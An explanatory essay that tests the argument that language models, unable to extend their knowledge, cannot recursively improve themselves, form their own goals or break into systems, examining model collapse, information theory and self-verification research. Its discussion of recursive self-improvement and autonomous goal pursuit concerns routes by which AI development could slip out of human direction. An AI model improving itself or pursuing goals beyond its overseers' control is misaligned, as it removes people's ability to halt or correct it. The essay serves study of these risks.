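# Would limits on reasoning and on learning new things keep an AI model from improving itself, forming its own goals or breaking into systems?

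## What is the claim, and what is knowledge extension?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or a piece of a word) should come next, adds that token to the text and repeats the step. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which produce answers, essays and working computer code this way. Several older worries about artificial intelligence now centre on these programs. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Another worry is independent goal formation, in which a model pursues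 an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it. A model might also carry out an intrusion, which means entering a computer system without its owner's authorization.

Some people meet these worries with an inability argument: a case that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The capability supposedly missing here is knowledge extension, which means gaining true and usable knowledge that was not in the training data. In steps:

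1. A language model cannot extend its knowledge.
2. To improve itself recursively, a model would have to extend its knowledge.
3. To form goals of its own, a model would have to extend its knowledge.
4. To break into a secured system, a model would have to extend its knowledge.
5. Therefore a language model will do none of these things.

The argument has a valid form. If an outcome requires an ability that the model lacks, the outcome will not happen. But the conclusion follows only if, in every line, "extend its knowledge" has the same meaning and "a language model" refers to the same thing.

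### Who holds it

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, defends a strong form of the first premise. In *Language models* (2025), he imagines a model with unlimited computing power whose training texts contain only physics from before 1915. "It will never derive Einstein's relativity," he writes, though it could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results in creative ways. He had earlier extended the claim to self-improvement on the podcast of the investment firm a16z. He said that models can improve themselves up to a point, but that beyond it "these models can only sort of generate what they have been trained on", as quoted in a summary of the episode, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025).

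Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025 that language models "in their purest form" are "incapable of inventing new things". Some months earlier, he had called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. He has kept to this view of the models, and at a 2026 conference he explained why he regards the whole period of language models as a detour (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, including science. Misra likewise asks for "an architectural advance". So the first premise, as its best-known defenders hold it, covers only one type of program, and any reassurance it gives lasts only as long as developers keep to that type.

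The fullest written version of the claim is Pickering's *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He argues that recursive self-improvement would require a system to draw new understanding from its own representations, and that a system with only language cannot check those representations against the world. He also denies that current models have persistent goals, but he does not derive this from a lack of knowledge. His essay does not cover intrusion. The five lines above are therefore a composite. People argue for the first two at length but mostly take the third and fourth for granted.

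Not everyone thinks the first premise matters. One commenter on the online essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, which discusses the claim that language models only remix their training texts, calls the question of whether they can create new knowledge "irrelevant". The commenter doubts that language models will reach human-level generality on their own, but says they do not have to, because engineers can add what people use to create knowledge: lasting memory, self-directed learning and a means of running experiments. On this view, the first premise describes only the bare model, while the danger would come from the model with these additions. The objection does not affect the second, third or fourth premise.

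### Weights, windows and agents

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine which token it will produce after a given text. During pretraining, a program sets these weights by feeding the model passage after passage, having it predict each next token, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more probable. A Princeton University (2025) summary of a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora compares the network to a population of small "experts" in individual concepts, with training strengthening the connections among those that helped to predict the word. The University of Rochester estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read all the training text.

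Developers then adjust the weights further by fine-tuning the model on good answers written by people and by applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People can do the scoring. If the output is a computer program or a mathematical proof, another program can run or check it. Anything that judges whether an output is correct, human or not, is called a verifier.

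After release, a model's weights stop changing, and it is then called a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, which has no effect on its weights. A frozen model can still receive new material through its context window, the text it can process at one time, which includes the user's question, any documents and the model's own output so far. Using this material without changing the weights is called in-context learning. The window has a fixed size, and in the simplest arrangement each token beyond that size pushes out the oldest one.

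A model can also use the window for a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning as text and then reads it back as input. Each token takes some computation, so a longer chain applies more computation to the question. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, just adding "Please think step by step" to a prompt can noticeably raise performance. LeCun grants that the method works "to some extent" but denies that it is real reasoning.

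An agent is a model inside a program that carries out what the model writes. If the model writes a search query, the program runs the search and puts the results in the window. If the model writes code, the program runs it and returns the output or the error message. Many agents can also save notes to a file and reopen them later.

### Four limits under one name

"It cannot go beyond its training" can mean at least four things.

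The first limit is on information. A system can use only the information it has received. A woman in a room without a phone cannot know whether her train is running late, however brilliant she is, because that fact has not reached her. Arguments from information theory concern this limit, including a theorem by Hector Zenil of King's College London. Web Directions complains that bloggers presented the theorem as proof that AI cannot improve itself and left out its assumptions.

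A learning limit, by contrast, lets a model use new facts but not retain them. A man with severe amnesia hears on Monday that his office has changed its door code, uses the new code all day, and tries the old one on Tuesday. Similarly, a frozen model without notes loses what it learned in a conversation when that conversation ends.

Misra's relativity example concerns neither of these. It concerns a concept limit, the inability to form concepts beyond those in the training data. A shopkeeper who thinks of numbers only as counts of things on a shelf can keep perfect records for forty years and never arrive at a number below zero, though his customers' debts would be easier to handle with one. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* draws the same line within science, between adding facts under an existing framework and devising a new vocabulary of concepts. (Misra's choice of year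 is awkward for his own example. Einstein had given up absolute time by 1905, so a library of physics that stops just before 1915 already contains the step that Misra says the model could not take.)

In a later essay, *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops* (2026), Misra explains what he thinks stands in the way. The digits of pi look random, and nobody who sees only the digits can guess the next one better than chance. Yet a very short formula generates them all:

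π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + 1/9 − …)

Training rewards a model for predicting outputs, in this case the digits. Misra claims that such training captures the statistics of the outputs but misses the short program behind them, and that arriving at a new scientific concept means discovering that program. This claim is about what training finds, so a model's format does not settle it. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of n tokens, there are Vⁿ possible full windows. A model without randomness assigns one next token to each, so there are V^(Vⁿ) possible models, a huge but finite number. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* points out that at least one of these models continues the words "Here is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis" with a correct proof, supposing that a proof exists and fits in the window. Whether any practical training method would find such a model is an empirical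 question.

Pi also illustrates the fourth limit, the reasoning limit, which is having too few steps to work out what one's knowledge implies. The formula determines the millionth digit, but a person who knows the formula by heart still doesn't know the digit. Similarly, the printed numbers in a sudoku puzzle determine the whole solution, but hardly anyone can fill in the grid at a glance. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram holds that for many systems no shortcut exists even in principle, so anyone who knows all the rules must still do an irreducible amount of computation to learn the outcome. He applies this to both people and AI, so it cannot by itself show that a model is worse off than its makers.

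Each of the four limits can occur alone. A mathematician on a long retreat without post or internet is under only the information limit. She remembers her results, may invent a new structure, and has months to work out its consequences. The man with amnesia, if he is a good physicist with a laboratory, can take new measurements, have an original idea about them and work it through in a day, but he forgets all of it overnight. A clerk may receive new reports daily, remember them all and have unlimited time for his calculations, but file everything under headings that someone else drew up. A chess master with two seconds left on the clock sees the whole board, has learned from thousands of games and could think of something new with more time.

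A model can have one of these limits without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for another, but the public dispute often fails to distinguish them. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* lists LeCun's 2024 complaints, which include a lack of persistent memory alongside a lack of reasoning and planning. A notebook would help with the memory but do little for the reasoning. The same mathematics can also be used to discuss two different limits. Misra explains the concept limit using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A Twitter user had earlier used the same quantity to argue that no program can make itself more intelligent, which is a point about information. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reproduces and disputes that reasoning.

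The slide between senses matters because the same achievement can count as knowledge extension in one sense and not in another. Suppose a model multiplies two twenty-digit numbers that have never appeared together in print. The product is correct, usable and absent from the training data, but it contains no information beyond the two numbers and the rules of multiplication. Two people who agree on these facts can still disagree about premise 1, because one means the information limit and says the model has added nothing, while the other means the reasoning limit and says the model has just got past such a limit.

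### What has the limit

The term "a language model" is also loose. It may mean one frozen model working alone, a model with tools and notes, or a developer's whole process for producing successive models, including its staff, data, experiments and computers. The four limits affect these very differently.

| | One frozen model alone | A model with tools and notes | The developer's whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
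| Information limit | Has its training data and whatever the user types | Can search, run code and read the results | Gathers new data, runs experiments, asks people |
| Learning limit | Holds by definition | Notes last, though the weights stay the same | New results can enter the training of the next model |
| Concept limit | In dispute | In dispute, though it can pick up concepts that it reads | People can supply new concepts; without them, in dispute |
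| Reasoning limit | Depends on the length of the chain of thought | Can pass long calculations to other programs | Depends on the budget for computing |

The first premise is strongest for the systems in the left-hand column, and its defenders often have those systems in mind. LeCun speaks of a "pure LLM" and says that one which generates many candidate answers, with a second network picking the best, is no longer pure. He can define the term that way, but his claim then doesn't cover combined systems, so their achievements can't refute it and it offers no assurance about them. Misra has worked with the kind of system in the middle column. According to the podcast summary, he repaired a cricket statistics site using an early form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up outside documents and places them in the model's window.

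For self-improvement, the right-hand column is disputed. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is. According to a summary on the news site FeedBagel, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" in 2008 for an AI that works on the machinery producing its own intelligence, whereas Good's machine only had to design better machines. Pickering accepts that models now write code, generate training data and evaluate outputs for their successors, and that this speeds up development. He denies that it is self-improvement, because people still choose the objectives and validate the data. The distinction matters because people can halt a process that cannot run without them. But his claim is about who directs the process, and it leaves open how capable the resulting models become.

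Once we specify what the limit means and what it applies to, the argument can fail in two ways. The limit may not hold. For instance, a frozen model cannot learn anything lasting, but a developer's process can. Or the limit may hold, but the outcome may not require the ability the model lacks, just as a burglar with no memory of yesterday can still climb through an open window.

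## Does information theory rule out self-improvement?

The best-known mathematical case against self-improvement is based on the information limit, the idea that a system that receives nothing from outside has nothing new to learn from. Hector Zenil made this case in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) that first appeared in January 2026. Zenil treats self-training as a dynamical system, which is a rule that turns each state into the next, and concludes that a model trained on its own output decays.

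### A model that trains its successor

Let P be the distribution of authentic data, meaning the probability of each possible text in the material that the model is supposed to learn. Let Qₜ be the distribution of texts that generation t of the model produces. The next generation trains on a mixture:

training mixture = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here αₜ is the share of fresh authentic data. If αₜ is 0.1 and the training set has 1,000 documents, 100 come from the world and 900 from the previous model. The next model is the distribution that best fits this mixture. When αₜ is zero, the process is closed-loop self-training, in which a model trains on its own output with no information from outside.

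Zenil proves that, in the idealized process, a model with unlimited capacity converges to P as long as α stays at some constant value above zero, because each generation removes a fraction α of the remaining error. With α at 0.1, about half a percent of the original error is left after 50 generations. He derives two failures for the case where α shrinks towards zero. He takes this case to be what recursive self-improvement means, since the system relies more and more on itself.

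He calls one of them entropy decay. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over different outcomes. Each model trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, and that sample can miss rare items. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts mention a rare disease and that the next model trains on 100 of those texts. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the new model copies the frequencies in its sample, it will then never mention the disease, and neither will any later model in the closed loop. A larger sample only shifts the problem to rarer items. Something that should appear once in a million texts is also missing from about 37% of samples of a million. Fresh data can repair the loss. If every generation's training set includes 10 authentic texts, the disease has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of reappearing each time, so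 it stays absent for about ten generations on average.

The other failure is variance amplification. Even a model that loses nothing outright will reproduce some frequencies slightly wrong. In a closed loop, each generation inherits the previous error and adds its own in a random direction. Random errors add up with the square root of their number, so after 100 generations the typical drift is ten times the error of one generation. With α at 0.1, each generation also moves a tenth of the way back towards the truth, and the drift levels off at about 2.3 times the error of one generation. Zenil finds that without this correction, only the range of possible values limits the drift.

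### What the proofs establish

The entropy theorem assumes no outside data, a finite sample, and a model flexible enough to reproduce the chance features of its sample. The early text uses these assumptions to derive a drop in expected entropy of at least some fixed positive amount in every generation. That result is too strong, because a model that always produces the same text has zero entropy, which can't fall any further.

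Zenil concedes the point in a later, heavily revised version of the paper, where he replaces his earlier claim with an exact but narrower result. Let diversity be the probability that two randomly drawn outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each time. It halves in 69 generations when N = 100 and in about 693,000 when N = 1,000,000. Population geneticists use the same formula for the random loss of gene variants in small populations. Zenil adds that the result describes pure resampling and not the training of neural networks in general. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost item could reappear, though nothing would restore its proper frequency.

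A fall in entropy also doesn't show whether a model has become worse or better, so the entropy proof alone doesn't establish the inference that follows it in the early text, that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". Suppose a model answers some question correctly 60% of the time. Under pure resampling it will eventually settle on a single answer, which will be correct in 60% of runs. Its entropy on the question falls to zero, but its accuracy, averaged over runs, is still 60%. If a teacher struck out every wrong answer, the entropy would also fall to zero, but the accuracy would rise to 100%.

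The revised paper has a simpler argument that does not depend on entropy decay at all. Training a successor R to predict the output of a model Q means minimizing

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which R cannot change, and D(Q‖R) is a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when R equals Q. Even with unlimited samples and perfect training, then, the best possible successor is an exact copy. The model with 60% accuracy gets a successor with 60% accuracy. This seems to be the soundest part of Zenil's case, and it says nothing about decay: imitating oneself perfectly just leads nowhere.

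It also shows that a small change can make the conclusion fail. Suppose a checker looks over the model's answers before training and removes two thirds of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 60 correct and about 13 wrong ones remain, and a successor that imitates those perfectly is right 82% of the time. The model wrote all the training text, and the improvement came from filtering by a checker that was far from perfect.

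Reinforcement learning often works this way, with a verifier scoring the model's output. In his early abstract, Zenil extends the conclusion to reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, but he argues for this rather than proving it. He reasons that if the verifier is trained on the model's output, the two form a closed loop and can drift away from the truth together. That is plausible for a verifier with no other source of information, but much less so for an independent one that merely makes mistakes, such as a test suite that misses some bugs.

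### Replacing old data or keeping it

The theory builds on earlier experiments, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024. In these experiments, each generation of a model learned from the output of the generation before. As Zenil recounts, both simple statistical models and language models rapidly lost diversity, and the rare cases at the edges of the distribution disappeared first. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of diversity and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output.

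The work had circulated as a preprint since 2023, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied to it before *Nature* published it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they argue that the result depends on discarding the old data. They found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. Earlier studies had tested forms of accumulation and concluded that real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the evidence from those studies fit better with collapse being avoided than delayed.

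A small calculation makes the difference visible. Suppose that the only thing to learn is an average, say people's height, and that an estimate from one batch of real data has an error variance of 1. Under replacement, each generation estimates the average from a new batch drawn from the previous estimate. Every batch adds a full unit of variance, so after t generations the variance is t. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pile, so its error counts with weight 1/t and adds only 1/t² to the variance. The total is

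1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this number and extends the theory to a wider range of statistical models.

| Batches so far | Variance if each batch replaces the last | Variance if all batches stay | Variance if every batch were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
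| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By the hundredth batch, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, and that share keeps falling towards zero, but the error stays bounded. *Position* (2025), a paper on the confusion around the term "model collapse", concludes more generally that keeping the real share above some minimum is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share approaches zero, but it makes a different comparison. In one of its tests, a simple model trains on 500 examples, either all real or partly synthetic, and the mixture gives the larger error. Larger models also suffer more once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. The table shows how both findings can be right. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues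 claim, the error stays bounded when data accumulate. But after 100 batches it is 163 times what 100 real batches would have given. It is also still higher than after the first batch, so the 99 synthetic batches did not improve the model, though they did no great harm.

Work from 2026 supports both findings. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that under pure replacement the distance from the true distribution must grow, at first with the square of the number of generations, and adds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey from August, says collapse is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. It warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, but lists accumulating real data among the remedies.

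Zenil now accepts that the system need not degenerate when α goes to zero, contrary to his early claim that it always does. In his revised model, the initial error disappears if the total of the fresh shares over all generations grows without limit. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the remaining error after 99 generations is 1% of the original and still falling. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the shares shrink too fast and the error never falls below half of the original. Sample sizes must also grow quickly enough to keep random errors small relative to the correction.

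So collapse is a risk of one particular way of handling data, and developers can avoid it by keeping their old data. But avoiding collapse doesn't by itself make a model better. Zenil's early text relied on a different theorem for the stronger claim that a closed system cannot improve.

### What the data-processing inequality limits

Suppose that a witness saw a car's number plate but missed the last digit. A clerk can copy her statement, summarize it or translate it into French, and none of this will recover the digit. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this observation. If M is an unknown fact, X is the evidence about it, and Y is anything produced from X without further access to M, then

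I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Zenil applied this to the sequence P → Qₜ → Qₜ₊₁. Whatever the current model has failed to capture about the world, its successor cannot recover from the current model's output.

That is correct for a closed loop. A model can't learn through self-training who won an election held after its data ended. But the inequality applies only if the successor's sole connection to the world is through the current model. A developer who keeps the original data breaks this condition, because the successor can learn something from those data that its predecessor missed.

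The larger question is what the inequality implies for abilities other than knowing facts about the outside world. Like multiplying two long numbers, factoring 8,633 into the primes 89 and 97 adds no information in the theory's sense, but the result helps someone who needs the factors. Factoring numbers hundreds of digits long is so hard that cryptographers rely on the difficulty to protect secrets.

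AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a larger example of the same point. It started with the rules and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. At each move, it used a neural network to guide a search through continuations. After each game, training adjusted the network to favour the moves that the search had ranked highest and to predict the actual winner. The stronger network then guided a better search, which gave it better moves to learn from.

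The rules of Go determine the value of every position, so in principle they contain everything there is to know about good play. The training improved play without adding information, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality. A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, the online essay mentioned earlier, makes the same point about Kolmogorov complexity. AlphaZero should play better after 10²⁰ games of self-play than after one, but the two versions have almost the same complexity, because a program that reproduces either one needs only the source code and the number of games.

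Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute the paradox to the classical measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in Go as soon as it learned the rules. For anyone else, how much there is to learn from something depends on how much computation they can do. They propose a new measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a computationally limited observer can extract from data. Formally, epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed limit on computation. Unpredictable noise is measured separately. To estimate epiplexity roughly, one can plot a model's prediction error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level.

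One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Running the rules produces recognizable objects, such as small "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, so it does not need the concept of a glider. A limited observer can predict the grid with far less computation once it has learned what gliders are and how they move. A model trained on such data may therefore contain more structure than the short program that generated the data. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create this kind of information, and they count useful synthetic data and AlphaZero's self-play among the cases that the classical measures fail to explain. They also caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. Their theory thus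 removes an objection to self-improvement, but it does not predict how far self-improvement would go.

The inequality also applies to Zenil's own remedy, which is to combine neural networks with a search for explicit explanations, such as a formula or a short program that would generate the data. One tool for this search, the Coding Theorem Method, runs large numbers of very small programs and counts how often each output appears. It treats an output as simple if many short programs produce it. This method is also a computation on data already in hand, so the early abstract is wrong to describe it as "escaping the data-processing inequality". If the inequality ruled out progress by a language model working on fixed data, it would also rule out progress by program search on the same data.

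In the revision, Zenil withdraws the claim and distinguishes the information in the data from the part that a learner can reach with a given budget, a distinction similar to that of Finzi and colleagues. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes holds a coin. The contents of the boxes determine where the coin is, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who may open only half of the boxes finds the coin half the time and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise they rule out half of the boxes and gain 1 bit, so the average gain is 5.5 bits. With a larger budget, they would gain more on average from the same boxes.

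He tested the idea on 48 hidden rules for generating sequences of zeros and ones. Each method saw the first 16 digits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network trained only on those 16 digits got 54% right, barely better than guessing. A method that searched a list of candidate rules and averaged the predictions of those that fitted the first 16 digits got 75%. The comparison favors the search, because its list included the true rule and the network had no such help. But it shows that a search can extract more from the same digits.

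The data-processing inequality describes one of the four limits, the information limit. A closed system might still raise its reasoning limit, provided some part of it can distinguish better answers from worse ones.

### From theorem to headline

Zenil's results concern a loop with no effective correction from outside. The blog post that prompted the complaint from Web Directions omits this condition from its title, "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* includes the condition in altered form, saying that models "need to be constantly trained with external, human-generated data" to avoid collapse.

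There are two mistakes in that sentence. One reader pointed out below the article that a model does not decay when nobody trains it, because its weights stay as they are. The same reader added that developers do not train models purely on their own output, and that if a training run makes a model worse, they delete the result and go back to the saved copy. (Even that precaution relies on an external signal, since somebody has to measure which of the two versions is better.)

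The other mistake is the word "human-generated". The revised paper lists sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers as external signals, none of which is text written by people. Zenil also notes that a huge amount of human text may correct very little if it only repeats what the model already contains. For the same reason, he does not accept self-play as a counterexample to his argument. AlphaZero generated all of its games, but the rules of the game determined who won.

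A second experiment with hidden rules shows how small the signal can be. The program began with 8 digits of a sequence and added one more in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, it added the digit predicted by its own best guess at the rule. In the other two, it received the true digit, at a random position in one and at the position where its leading candidate rules' predictions differed most in the other.

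| Source of the added digits | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Exact rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| True digits at random positions | 99% | 88% |
| True digits where the candidate rules disagreed | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's chosen rule agreed with every digit it had accepted, so by its own records the closed program was doing as well as the others. The difference in success came from at most fourteen digits and no human writing. These are toy sequences with a limited list of possible rules, so the success rates reveal little about language models, but the results do show why a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that it has improved.

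The claim that a closed loop cannot improve therefore rules out AI self-improvement only if AI developers run closed loops. They have no reason to do so when they can get outside feedback by running a program or checking a proof.

Zenil still has an objection that the corrected mathematics does not address. In chess, the definition of a win never changes, but a system that tried to improve itself in every field would need better and better ways of judging its own work. In an unfamiliar science, it would have to decide what to measure and which experiment could prove it wrong. The more of this judging it did itself, the more easily it could mistake agreement with itself for progress. How serious this problem is depends partly on the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them.

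## How far can a model improve by judging its own work?

People can often recognize a right answer that they could not have produced. Someone stuck on a crossword clue usually sees at once that the printed solution fits. If language models share this asymmetry, a developer can have a model judge its own answers and then train it on the ones it rates highest. The cycle has five steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
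2. The same model, given a different prompt, scores every answer.
3. A program throws away the answers with low scores.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the remaining ones.
5. The new model goes back to step 1.

Only the questions come from outside. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the quantity that drives this cycle. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a model f writes. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is the model's accuracy. A verifier g scores each answer y to a question x, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The filtered answers then have the distribution

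f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(score of y)

and the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

The gap is the difference in quality between the filtered and the unfiltered answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The next model improves by at least the gap, minus whatever it loses by imitating the filtered answers imperfectly.

### What a second round adds

For example, a model might answer correctly 30% of the time and, when checking its answers, accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 66% of the answers it kept would be right. The gap between the model's original accuracy and the accuracy of the kept answers is about 36 percentage points, and a successor that imitated the kept answers perfectly would be right about 66% of the time.

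How much a second round helps depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. If its errors are independent, each remaining wrong answer again has only a 20% chance of getting through, and accuracy rises to about 90%. If it always accepts the same wrong answers, the second round removes none of those that passed the first.

| Rounds completed | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if the same wrong answers always pass |
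|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% |
| 3 | 98% | 66% |

A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer will often lead it to approve that answer too, so real cycles of self-judging will probably stall. If the model's errors in judging were independent of its errors in answering, each round would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by 4.5, and the model would soon be almost perfect.

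### Where the improvement comes from

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that the data-processing inequality applies to this cycle and explain the improvement as a gain in computation. They propose that training makes it easier for a model to express "hidden knowledge" it already has.

A program that always picks a model's most likely next word can miss the model's most probable reply. Suppose the model begins its reply with "Either" 60% of the time and with "Both" 40% of the time. After "Either", it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each complete reply has a probability of 6%. After "Both", it continues in the same way nine times out of ten, which gives one complete reply a probability of 36%. The program starts with "Either" and so produces a 6% reply instead of the 36% one.

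A model can easily score a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but no known method can quickly find the most probable of all possible replies in every case. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean training that makes a model reliably give the replies it already rates highest, whether by probability or some other measure.

Sharpening helps only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be correct. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of several models and kept each model's most probable answer. This was often more accurate than picking the most likely word at each step.

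The good answer also has to appear in the sample. If its probability is 1 in 50, it appears about once in 50 attempts, but if its probability is one in a million, the developer will probably never see it. Huang and colleagues prove that any method limited to drawing answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the best answer. They also show that reinforcement learning can avoid this limit by trying unusual answers, but only under further assumptions about the model.

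A model does not improve when it trains on its own text without judging whether that text is correct. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two openly available models write a billion tokens per round and trained them on the result. After three rounds without any prompt text, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. Keeping only a third of the texts, chosen by the probability the model assigned to them, at best left the score unchanged. Probability is useful for scoring answers to a maths problem, but open-ended text has no right answer that probability could help identify.

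Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because people designed the methods, which brought in intelligence from outside the model. Their experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they never asked a model to judge correctness. A model can still make the judgments in a self-improvement cycle that people designed.

### How soon the improvement stops

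Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of many sizes and measured how much accuracy improved when each model filtered its own answers. The smallest models gained almost nothing on maths problems, even though some of their answers were right. Among larger models, filtering cut the error rate by a larger proportion as the computing power used in pretraining increased, at least with the more stable ways of scoring.

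A model may be unable to verify answers to a task even when the task is easy to verify in principle. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. On four-by-four puzzles, a model with 72 billion weights solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. Three smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing, presumably because they couldn't check the grids reliably.

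When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school-level maths problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights levelled off at a similar pace. Some of the apparent progress in the first round was only the smaller models learning to write their answers in the required format.

Pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right, rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k. If a model answers a question correctly only once in a hundred attempts and then rejects that answer when checking its own work, training makes the correct answer even rarer. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the model settles on wrong answers to some questions.

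Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. Let Uₛ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and Uᵥ its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best, with lower values counting as greater capability. The difference G = Uₛ − Uᵥ drives both downwards:

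dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)  and  dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

The constants k and b set how strongly the gap drives the change. Since α is larger than β, the solver improves faster than the verifier, and the gap between them shrinks. Both approach a limit exponentially, so each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 40%, less than 1% of the distance is left after ten rounds.

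The limit depends on the starting gap. With Uₛ = 2, Uᵥ = 1, α = 3, β = 1 and b = 0, the solver falls by 1.5 and the verifier by 0.5, so they meet at 0.5. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start because the verifier improved too. Both then stop changing because there is no gap left between them.

Sun and colleagues chose these equations because they describe the observed pattern, and did not derive them from how neural networks learn. The curves fitted the uncertainty measured over ten rounds well, with R² above 0.9, but a curve with an adjustable start, speed and endpoint will fit most data that level off smoothly. A model can also have low uncertainty and still be wrong. The first two rows of this table show that accuracy did rise for two small models on the problems they trained on.

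| | Phi-4-mini, harder maths | Phi-4-mini, school maths | Llama-3.2-3B, harder maths | Llama-3.2-3B, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| After self-improvement | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| With some outside answers | 46.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 87.9% |

In the third row, answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced some of the self-selected ones. The results were similar whether these answers were added early, late or evenly throughout training. An outside signal can lift a model past the ceiling only if it is better than the model's own judgment, which is probably why the answers helped on the harder problems but not on school maths, where DeepSeek-V3 itself scored only 91%.

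### Self-marking against an answer key

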